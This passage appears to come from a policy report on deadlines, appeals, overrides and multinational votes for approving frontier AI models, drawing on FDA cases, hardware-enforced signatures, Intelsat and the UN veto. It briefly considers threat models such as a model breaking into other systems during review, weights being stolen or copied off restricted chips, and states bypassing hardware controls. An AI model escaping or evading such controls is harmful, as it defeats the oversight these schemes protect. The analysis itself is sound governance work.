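The best evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of a safety review comes from American drug regulation. The FDA worked without time limits until Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies began paying for reviews, and in return the FDA accepted targets of 12 months for an ordinary drug, later cut to 10, and six months for a priority drug. It had to meet the target for nine drugs out of ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. If it missed a target, the drug stayed under review, so silence meant neither approval nor refusal.

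The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the act, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. The new fees also paid for more staff, so the deadlines do not explain the whole drop.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month target, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

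Carpenter and his co-authors then compared what happened after approval to drugs approved in the last two months before the target date and to all the others, 337 drugs in total. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Last-minute approvals had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. The researchers suspect that officials ran short of time for the final stage of review, when they settle the label and plan how to manage the drug's risks.

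The FDA disputed an earlier version of this study, published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, because of mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter admitted the mistakes but said the FDA's own records also contained errors. His conclusion held after the correction. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* gave the new figures: 15 percent of 88 drugs approved just before their deadlines had severe safety problems, against 5 percent of 226 others. That is only about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably.

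Two later studies disagree about whether the timing of a drug's approval is linked to later safety problems. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no link between approval timing and later warnings or withdrawals. The researchers were FDA officials, and two of them had helped write a 2008 critique of Carpenter's work. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) studied 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety problems. It counted the FDA's safety communications as well as warnings and withdrawals, for a total of 123 events. The FDA officials had only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new warnings, so they could easily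 have missed a real effect.

Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of problems, so fast reviews were not dangerous in general. Perhaps officials approve the easy cases early and are left with the difficult ones as the deadline approaches. This could explain some of Carpenter's result too, though his comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably harder still.

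The evidence is also mixed on whether faster review made drugs less safe overall. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings before and after the 1992 act. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* found an increase but could not establish that faster approval caused it.

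Officials also hurry when no law sets a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.6 percent of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of harmful effects. A rush to improve the FDA's annual figures would have produced a peak in September, when its budget year ends. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending applications before the new year.

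Cohen and colleagues suggest that the rush produces so many approvals, rather than refusals, because approvals count publicly as output, while refusals draw protests from companies and patients. The harm from a bad approval appears much later. In the study by Downing and colleagues, the median time to the first safety problem was 4.2 years.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. The estimate uses reports of deaths that a drug is only suspected of causing, and it leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. The researchers acknowledge that if regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried review could do more good than harm.

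These studies provide strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions, and weaker evidence that the bunched decisions are worse. A scheme for AI models can guard against both with little added burden. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which regulators re-examine approvals granted in a deadline rush before they take effect. If a model were approved on the last day of a 30-day review, for example, a second team could spend three more days checking the main findings. The law could also fine a late agency less heavily, so that an official with real doubts would be freer to miss the deadline.

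### Stopping the clock and releasing in stages

To be fair to reviewers, a scheme can stop the clock until the developer supplies missing information. But whoever can stop the clock can also delay the decision. An agency running late on a 30-day review can ask for another document on day 29, and two 20-day interruptions would extend the review to 70 days. An agency can also gain time by refusing an application. Carpenter and colleagues note that an FDA refusal before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation than a bad approval.

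It helps to agree on the list of documents and tests before the clock starts. Reviewers could then stop the clock only for an item on the list or a danger they discover during testing. They should also publish the date and reason for each stop, so that outsiders can see whether an agency regularly asks its questions in the last week.

Releasing a model in stages makes these choices less drastic. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and as reversible as possible, and a limited preview meets both conditions. If reviewers don't respond by the deadline, the developer could be allowed to begin a preview with users they have accepted, but general availability would still require enough approvals. An agency's missed deadline should not allow anyone to publish a model's weights.

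The stages could also have different thresholds. With the five reviewers above, a preview that needs three approvals would start after about 10 days for a typical safe model, and general availability, which would need four, would follow about six days later. If the remaining reviewers found a danger before then, only a small group would have the model.

A preview is only a partial test because its users are mostly defenders, so a month without incidents reveals little about what criminals would try. It can also leak, as the preview of Mythos did on its first day. A preview can also delay the decision indefinitely, since the chosen users may like having a capability that their competitors lack. It therefore needs its own end date, after which the reviewers must either allow a wider release or explain what still worries them.

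### What a delay costs and what it buys

Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues against making developers wait for approval. Developers often produce new models within months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Foreign companies would keep releasing models during an American review, some with open weights, so criminals could get similar capabilities elsewhere. He would rather fund CAISI to test models and spend more on repairing insecure software.

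The comparison with aircraft is a weak objection to a scheme with a firm deadline. Trump's June order allows 30 days, and the AI Safety Board bill would give its board 45. The four holds of 2026 lasted between 12 and 34 days. Castro's point about foreign models is a much stronger objection, but how strong depends on how far the new model is ahead of its rivals. If they are three months behind, a one-month delay can still give defenders a useful head start.

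For hacking abilities, that head start is valuable because software can be patched. Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and that defenders with early access fix 2 percent of the remaining flaws each day. They fix 455 in the first 30 days, 248 in the next 30 and 135 in the 30 after that. Each extra month buys less safety, while users continue to wait and rivals continue to catch up. Another day is worthwhile only if

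*f* × *N* × *h* > *c*

where *f* is the share of the remaining flaws that defenders fix in a day, *N* is the number of flaws left, *h* is the expected harm from releasing the model with one flaw unfixed, and *c* is the cost of a day's delay. Once a rival releases an equally capable model, *h* falls sharply, because attackers can find the same flaws without the model under review.

A hold on a model has most of the drawbacks of delay and few of the benefits if defenders can't use the model in the meantime. OpenAI's partners could use GPT-5.6 to look for flaws during its hold, whereas the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at first left outside defenders without either model.

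Castro observes that many critical systems already run on outdated software with known flaws. This weakens the case for a delay, because a patch doesn't protect a system until it is installed. A hospital that takes six months to update its systems gains little from a 30-day delay. But if its software supplier can install updates remotely, 30 days may be enough. Reviewers could ask the owners of critical systems how quickly they install patches, and set the length of a preview accordingly.

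A month's delay alone protects much less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because new vaccines take far longer than that to develop. For biological risks, a delay helps only if the developer uses it to improve the safeguards or the reviewers use it to get better evidence.

Waiting also costs a developer less than the lost sales suggest, because it can usually keep using the model internally. This makes a short delay easier to accept, but it widens the gap between what the developer has and what everyone else can prepare for. The model could also be stolen or break into other systems during the review. To reduce those risks, the review period has to start before internal use, as in Amodei's proposal for models that train their successors.

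## Letting another body overrule a refusal or an approval

When reviewers refuse a model or miss their deadline, the developer will look for someone who can reverse the result. An override gives that power to another body, such as a court, a minister or an appeal board. That body can speed up a release by overriding a refusal, or it can override an approval to stop the release or recall a model that is already out.

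Wrongly overriding a refusal is the harder mistake to correct, because nobody can recall published weights.

### How an appeal can undo the threshold

Take the five independent reviewers from the earlier example, who each approve a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2. Under unanimity, 59.0 percent of safe models and 0.03 percent of dangerous ones pass. Now add an equally accurate and independent appeal body that may release anything the five refused, and suppose that developers appeal against every refusal. The shares that pass become

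- safe models: 0.5905 + 0.4095 × 0.9 = 95.9 percent
- dangerous models: 0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.2 = 20.0 percent

A dangerous model is now as likely to be released as if the appeal body had reviewed it alone, so the five reviewers provide almost no protection. If two such appeal bodies must agree, 4.0 percent of dangerous models pass, still six times as many as under a simple four-of-five rule.

The appeal causes so many false approvals because the new body ignores what the five reviewers found, treating a model that all five refused the same as a model that only one refused. If developers can appeal only when exactly one reviewer has refused, false approvals fall to 0.16 percent. This is equivalent to requiring five approvals out of six.

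| Rule | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, no appeal | 59.0% | 0.03% |
| Unanimity, one appeal body can release | 95.9% | 20.0% |
| Unanimity, two appeal bodies must agree to release | 92.2% | 4.0% |
| Unanimity, one appeal body, lone refusals only | 88.6% | 0.16% |
| Four of five, no appeal | 91.9% | 0.67% |

A designer who wants an appeal because unanimity blocks too many safe models should therefore usually lower the threshold instead.

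Asking the appeal body to apply a higher standard helps less than one might expect. If it passes only 50 percent of the safe models it sees and 2 percent of the dangerous ones, 79.5 percent of all safe models and 2.0 percent of all dangerous ones pass overall. Both results are worse than under a rule requiring approval from four of five bodies.

New evidence can help much more. If it is good enough for the appeal body to pass 99 percent of safe models and 1 percent of dangerous ones, then overall 99.6 percent of safe models and 1.0 percent of dangerous ones are approved. But the original reviewers already know the model and could use the same evidence, so it makes sense to send the case back to them first.

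A court that reviews only the procedure barely changes the threshold for approval. Suppose it finds a fault in a tenth of refusals, regardless of whether the model is safe, and orders the same five reviewers to vote again. Then 61.5 percent of safe models and 0.04 percent of dangerous ones pass. Procedural review protects developers from unfair treatment without asking judges to decide whether a model is dangerous.

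### One-way and two-way overrides

The appeal body in the table has a one-way override, so it can release a model the reviewers refused but cannot stop one they approved. Another body could hold the reverse power. If three of five reviewers must approve and one more body can then stop the release, 89.2 percent of safe models and 1.2 percent of dangerous ones pass. Requiring four of five approvals without the extra body is again better on both counts, so the power to stop an approved model is worth having mainly when its holder knows something the reviewers did not, such as a new jailbreak discovered after launch.

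A body with a two-way override can reverse any approval or refusal. If it re-examines every case and is as accurate as a single reviewer, it approves 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones, whatever the reviewers decide. Even rare intervention can let more dangerous models through. Suppose a minister with the same accuracy takes over one case in twenty, chosen without regard to danger, from a committee that needs four of its five members to approve a release. The share of dangerous models approved then rises from 0.67 to 1.6 percent.

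### The Health Secretary and emergency contraception

Plan B One-Step is a pill that reduces the chance of pregnancy after unprotected sex. In 2011 girls under 17 needed a prescription for it, and in February its maker, Teva, asked the FDA to remove that requirement. The agency's drug centre concluded that adolescents could use the pill safely without a doctor, and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed. On 7 December, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, Kathleen Sebelius, directed her to refuse. Hamburg announced the refusal the same day in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step* (2011) and made clear that she thought the evidence supported approval.

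Sebelius argued that Teva's studies did not cover all the ages at which girls could buy the pill. She wrote that about 10 percent of girls begin to menstruate by age 11.1, and that younger girls differ from older ones in understanding and behaviour. President Obama backed her.

Women's health advocates, minors and parents were already suing the FDA over an older request, a 2001 citizen petition to make such pills available without a prescription. The FDA rejected the petition five days after Sebelius stepped in. In April 2013, federal judge Edward Korman ruled in *Tummino v. Hamburg* that both decisions were "arbitrary, capricious, and unreasonable" and gave the FDA 30 days to grant the petition.

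His strongest point was that the FDA had told Teva it did not need to enrol a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13, so Sebelius had rejected the application for lacking data that the agency had waived. She also never explained why girls of 13 to 16, whose ability to use the pill she did not question, should still need a prescription. In May, when the government wanted to delay compliance during its appeal, Korman (2013) described her action as "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent".

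The Secretary's power to intervene is less clear. Hamburg herself said that Congress had given the Secretary "the actual authority for decision-making in these matters", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Korman replied that Congress had entrusted these decisions primarily to the FDA, and that the Secretary had formally delegated her authority to the commissioner. A scheme for AI models can avoid this argument by stating who may override whom, on what grounds, and whether a minister who has delegated a decision can take it back.

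In this case, Sebelius stopped an approval and Korman reversed a refusal. Korman's override is easier to defend as a model for other schemes, because he tested Sebelius's reasons against the agency's own evidence and policies, whereas she offered no new evidence.

### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the advice of its outside advisers. The drug's maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent committee predicted that they would fail. Biogen later argued that one of them, Study 302, had shown a benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether that study could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, given the other trial's conflicting results. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

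The committee could only advise, so the FDA did not need a formal override. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug under a different standard. Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, explained this "accelerated" route to the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). It requires evidence that a drug affects a marker of the disease, and that the effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly reduced one such marker, amyloid plaque in the brain. Dunn acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed this route.

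*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), an investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, found that the FDA changed its approval standard late. The agency had considered ordinary approval for nine months, until an internal expert council gave an unfavourable opinion on 7 April 2021. Three weeks later, officials told Biogen that they were considering accelerated approval. They did not consult the council or the advisory committee about that route. Dunn had told the committee the previous November that the FDA was not using amyloid as a substitute measure of benefit. The director of the FDA's statistics office objected that the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval.

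The FDA says it responded to the committee's advice. Its officials called the vote a "reset point" that led them to consider the other route, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FDA documents show struggle over approval of new Alzheimer's drug from Biogen*. They also told the congressional investigators that they had relied on results from three drug programmes, not all of which were available in November. These are legitimate reasons to reopen a decision, but also good reasons to ask the committee again, since it had answered a different question on less evidence.

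Three committee members resigned, and one called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The label at first covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested aducanumab only in people at an early stage. The FDA narrowed the label after a month. Several large hospitals and insurers declined to provide or pay for the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had estimated peak revenue of $18 billion a year, but the drug earned $3 million in 2021. By May 2022 the company was dismantling most of its sales operation for the drug.

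None of this proves that the drug did not work. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that removes plaque, had slowed decline in a trial with 1,795 patients. A similar drug from Roche failed two months later. But the resignations suggest that an agency can lose its advisers' trust if it changes the standard without consulting them again. Hospitals and insurers also limited the effect of the approval, because patients needed them to give the drug and pay for it, whereas someone who wants to misuse an AI model does not need the cooperation of such institutions.

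### Who may appeal, and what they can see

Teva reached an agreement with the FDA to sell Plan B One-Step to women aged 15 and over, with proof of age, instead of challenging the refusal of its application in court. The petitioners continued their lawsuit, and Korman credited them, not Teva, with the outcome in his June 2013 memorandum in *Tummino v. Hamburg*. Teva still benefited, and stood to gain three years as the only company allowed to sell such a pill without restrictions.

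Frontier developers have good reason not to sue a regulator whose goodwill they need for their next product. The court challenge to the directive against Fable 5 came from another company, Legion Legaltech, rather than the developer. If only the developer can appeal, an official's abuse of a veto may therefore go unchallenged. Customers who lose access to a model should be able to appeal too.

An appeal body open to both sides would hear mostly requests for release, because developers notice every refusal, while the people whom a dangerous model would harm usually don't know that a review has taken place. Letting any outvoted reviewer appeal an approval would correct some of this imbalance, because that reviewer knows the evidence and has already found a problem.

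Whoever appeals also needs the record of the decision. Sebelius's memorandum was short but public, so Korman could rebut it sentence by sentence. He learned of the FDA's waiver of the missing data only because the petitioners submitted statements from scientists who had worked on the studies. For aducanumab, the House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year, and the FDA could not supply a complete record of them.

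The FDA published its review of aducanumab, including the statisticians' objections and senior officials' reasons for overruling them, as Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reported. An AI scheme should require at least as much from anyone who overrides a decision. Their published reasons should identify the finding they reject and any new evidence or change of standard. Officials could give classified details to the appeal body in private.

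### Time limits and the expiry of emergency orders

Korman had already ruled against the FDA in 2009. He told it to reconsider the petition but set no deadline for most of that work, and the agency took almost three years. He called its conduct "an administrative agency filibuster", and in 2013 he ordered the result himself. A frontier model may be obsolete long before such a dispute ends. A scheme could give an appeal body two weeks to decide, and the original reviewers two more if it sends the case back. If the reviewers miss their deadline, the appeal body should make the decision itself, since automatic release would reward a developer for overloading the reviewers.

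Emergency orders need an expiry date because officials issue them on incomplete evidence and may be slow to admit a mistake. But an order that expires too often creates a new danger. Suppose that officials suspend ten models, eight of them safe, and that each order lapses after 30 days unless an independent body extends it. If that body is as accurate as one of the five reviewers and judges afresh each time, it releases the following numbers on average:

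| End of | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Second 30 days | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Third 30 days | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The first expiry frees most of the safe models. By the third, almost all the models still suspended are dangerous, so another fresh review mainly gives them another chance to be approved. The same body would probably repeat some of its earlier judgements, which would weaken both effects. A reasonable rule would be to let an emergency order last 30 days, allow one extension, and then require a full review by all five bodies. A refusal at that point would stand until the developer offered new evidence or a repaired model.

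Approvals based on incomplete evidence should expire too. When the FDA approved aducanumab, it gave Biogen more than eight years, until August 2029, to complete the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit. An appeal body that is unsure about a model could instead permit a 60-day preview that would end unless the developer produced the missing results.

### Whether the model stays available during the appeal

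If an appeal automatically suspends an approval, anyone with the right to appeal can delay a release. If it never does, a dangerous model may do its harm before the appeal body decides. Let *q* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *a* the harm it would then do each day, and *r* the daily loss from withholding it if it is safe. Keeping the model available is better only if

*q* × *a* < (1 − *q*) × *r*

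Suppose again that 5 percent of models are dangerous. Models that exactly three of the five reviewers approve include 27 safe ones for every dangerous one, so such a model should stay available during an appeal if *a* is less than 27 times *r*. Models without unanimous approval include only about eight safe ones for every dangerous one, so the case for making them available during the appeal is much weaker.

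The formula does not work for published weights, because the harm continues after the appeal ends, so publication should always wait until the time for appeals has passed. The formula also understates the loss from withdrawing a model that businesses already use, as Fable 5's customers discovered.

A good default is to keep the last terms that nobody disputes. Plan B One-Step stayed on sale after Sebelius's decision, but girls under 17 still needed a prescription. For an AI model, users of a limited preview could keep their access while the developer and the reviewers argued about general availability. If the dispute were about the preview itself, those users would have to wait too.

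## Giving several countries a vote

States that want to share the approval of frontier models have to agree on the threshold themselves, and any of them can stay out if it dislikes the result. No court or minister can overrule them the way a court can overrule a national agency, where the law of one country binds both. The state whose company built the model already has it, so the others need some way to enforce a refusal.

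Two kinds of proposal address these problems, though neither is in force. One would build the vote into the chips that run AI. The other would give the leading state most of the votes and let its allies block a few important decisions.

### Chips that need several governments' signatures

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a second, tamper-resistant processor to AI chips. The processor could show other countries how the owner has used a chip, or it could enforce rules directly, for example by stopping the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

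Governments would change the rules in four steps:

1. Each participating government, called an approver, holds a secret cryptographic key. Manufacturers store the matching public keys in every chip.
2. Governments that agree to a new set of rules sign it with their keys.
3. The chip checks the signatures and installs the rules only if enough approvers have signed.
4. The rules expire after a set time, such as three months. If the owner has not installed new ones by then, the chip locks.

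Without the expiry date, a state could avoid a new restriction by never updating its chips.

In the basic design every approver must sign, so each has a veto over new rules. Aarne and Petrie would limit the group to a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one signature. Unanimity makes it hard for some members to use the rules against another. But it is slow, and the approver most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules are, because no restriction can pass without its consent.

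When a release needs everyone's consent, by contrast, the most cautious body decides. The difference comes from what is allowed by default. In the basic design, chips can do anything the rules do not forbid. Aarne and Petrie also describe a version that starts with a ban on all large computations and adds exceptions over time. Each exception would work like an approval, and the most cautious state could block it. States therefore need to agree on the default before they can judge whether a veto would make them safer.

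The alternative to unanimity is a *k* of *n* vote, in which some states may have several votes. A state can block a rule alone if it has *n* − *k* + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on that many. Otherwise, other states could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, or threaten to do so until that country shared its technology. A state might still accept a lower threshold for passing rules if it could not predict whether it would usually be in the majority.

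### Four states under two thresholds

Suppose four states, North, East, South and West, have one vote each. A new safety rule would benefit North, East and South by 10 units each and leave West 4 units worse off, for a net gain of 26.

If all four must sign, West can hold out. It needs at least 4 units in compensation, but it can demand almost all of the 30 units the others would gain. The rule may fail if the others misjudge how little West would accept.

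If three of four signatures are enough, the other three can adopt the rule and leave West with its loss of 4. But they could also adopt a rule that gives each of them 1 unit and makes West lose 100, for example by slowing the chips West depends on. The four together would then lose 97.

| Rule | Who can be outvoted | Who can hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Four of four | Nobody | Any state |
| Three of four | Any one state | Any two states together |
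| Four of five votes, two of them North's | East, South or West, if alone | North alone, or any two of the others |

The last rule gives the strongest state a veto without giving one to everybody.

Expiry dates give states another way to hold out. If all four must sign the next set of rules, West can refuse until the current rules expire and every chip locks. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. A majority of four is three, so two states could still lock the chips by refusing together.

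Letting any single state extend the rules would remove this threat, but a state could then publicly sign stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for a hidden data centre. With four states, requiring two signatures for an extension is a reasonable compromise, since three states would have to refuse before the chips locked, and a cheating state would need another state's help. Aarne and Petrie also suggest storing each government's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which could make conflicting signatures impossible.

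Another option is to keep the power to lock the chips, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of every major state. This would be more practical if it covered only chips used for AI research, because a dispute between governments would then not shut down models that critical systems already rely on.

### A fallback for the outvoted state

A chip with expired rules could fall back on a restrictive set of permanent baseline rules instead of locking. These would allow any computation on a small enough group of chips, and perhaps the continued use of models the approvers had already found safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. A state that disliked a new rule could refuse to install it and let its chips revert to the baseline.

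In the four-state example, suppose West would lose 20 units under the baseline. West would still accept the safety rule, under which it would lose only 4. If the others passed the rule under which West would lose 100, it would revert to the baseline and lose 20 instead. The fallback limits how much a majority can take from a dissenting state, which makes a three-of-four voting rule easier to accept.

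A generous baseline makes it easy to escape good rules as well as bad ones. It may also become more dangerous over time, because better methods let developers train more capable models on fewer chips. A strict baseline would rule out frontier research, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any scheme that could exclude them from it indefinitely. They also think a baseline would be very hard to build into the first versions of the technology.

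Signatures would control training better than release. A chip often cannot detect whether a computation is dangerous, because the danger depends on how someone uses the result. An attacker might also need to break into only one chip to copy a model out of the system, and could then run the model on older chips that lack the extra processor.

### Whether states would keep such an agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to study when a state would break an agreement. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each side and winning an AI race be worth *W*. Let *d* be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the probability that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement if

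*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below 74 percent. If *W* is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. The result depends heavily on how much each government wants to win, which nobody can measure well. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive than it is in the model.

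Under signed rules, a state that secretly learned to bypass the chips' restrictions could veto every change to the rules, leaving its rivals bound while it did as it liked. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which states only verify one another's behaviour would probably be more stable. If one side cheated, the others could respond at once. But such an agreement would rely on the threat of retaliation for enforcement, so no vote could physically stop a model.

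### Weighted votes in a joint project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, goes further and proposes that several countries build the most advanced models together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is still useful because it gives specific vote shares.

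The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on investment. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be reserved for all countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could buy non-voting shares.

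The United States could therefore take most decisions alone. But deploying a model and releasing its weights are among the "major decisions", which need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, according to the note's summary. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, which would leave the allies with much less power.

The nine founders have 67 percent of the votes, barely more than two-thirds, so nobody else could stop a release they all supported. Under the version in the summary, any four founders could block a release. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would hold 7.5 percent of the votes. But under the draft treaty, the United States could replace their votes with 7.2 percent from the later members and other countries.

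The non-voting shares could weaken the allies further. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes. A treaty should therefore specify how to count non-voting shares, and include the requirement that founders agree.

Forethought would also give the allies technical means of enforcing their votes. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. If a founder could use the kill switches alone, it could shut down the whole project, even though its vote alone could not block a release.

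### The precedent of Intelsat

The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's voting rules. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the United States' votes plus another 12.5 percentage points from other members.

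For some decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent. The European members could delay a launch for 60 days, but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States.

The table shows how large a minority could block an important decision if the United States supported it, using Intelsat's original vote shares.

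| Rule | Consent needed | Minority that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, first 60 days | United States plus 12.5 points | More than 27.4% of votes |
| Intelsat, some decisions after 60 days | United States plus 8.5 points | More than 31.4% of votes |
| Proposed AI project, summary | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | More than a third of votes, or any four founders |
| Proposed AI project, draft treaty | Two-thirds of votes | More than a third of votes |

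Intelsat achieved global coverage within five years, and its members made most decisions unanimously. The United States quickly got favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them, and from 1973 new agreements capped its share at 40 percent. This is good evidence that dominant countries sometimes accept limits on their power over an important technology.

Intelsat is weaker evidence that the United States would give other countries a vote over AI. Satellites needed ground stations abroad, so the United States had to obtain some foreign consent, and it also wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union. An American AI company can serve foreign users over the internet without ground stations. The allies' main leverage would be the equipment and materials that chipmakers need. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold these, but admits that many such threats seem unlikely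 today and would become plausible only if governments believed AGI was close.

### The Security Council's veto

In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Pérez Gil (2026) explains in *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council* that an abstention does not count as a veto. A permanent member can therefore let a resolution pass without endorsing it.

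The great powers would not have joined the UN without a veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in a research note on the UN Charter, write that the US Congress insisted on one and that the Soviet Union would have needed one too. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Stalin refused to let smaller states judge the actions of the great powers. According to Global Governance Forum's *The birth of the United Nations*, the Charter still gave vetoes to fewer members than the League of Nations, which had given one to every member.

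The veto has often prevented the council from doing its job. Participants in a discussion summarised by Carnegie Endowment (2024) said that even the threat of a veto keeps important issues from being addressed. The number of vetoes cast therefore understates the veto's effect. Engelsberg Ideas' *Hamstrung by history* adds that permanent members have consistently protected their allies from sanctions, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba and the United States does with Israel.

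The veto has also proved hard to limit. It does not apply to procedural matters, but a permanent member can veto the decision on whether a matter is procedural. Within a couple of years of the Charter's signing, the Soviet Union was using the veto on questions unrelated to war and peace. *UN executive council beyond an outdated paradigm* notes that every permanent member must ratify a change to the Charter, so none can lose the veto without its own consent.

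Pérez Gil credits the veto with preventing war among the great powers for 81 years. But he also credits nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the veto contributed. *Hamstrung by history* makes the more modest claim that the veto kept the great powers engaged with the UN, which is easier to accept.

If any major state could veto the recall of an AI model, a developer's home government could keep a dangerous model available, much as permanent members of the UN Security Council shield their allies. A treaty could avoid this by letting a majority order a temporary recall. A veto over releases would be safer for the public, but a rival state could use it to block every model until its own companies caught up. The United States and China would be very unlikely to accept such a veto from each other unless both trusted a third party to judge whether an objection was really about safety.

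The Baruch Plan for international arms control, which the United States presented in June 1946, was the first attempt to share control over a dangerous new technology through the UN. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan that December, then vetoed it in the Security Council in June 1948.

### What exists now

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to share decisions about it. Their trade negotiators discussed AI in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, the two countries announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

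On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help each government judge its own companies' models, but it would not give either government access to the other's models or a vote on their release.

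Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When an interviewer asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

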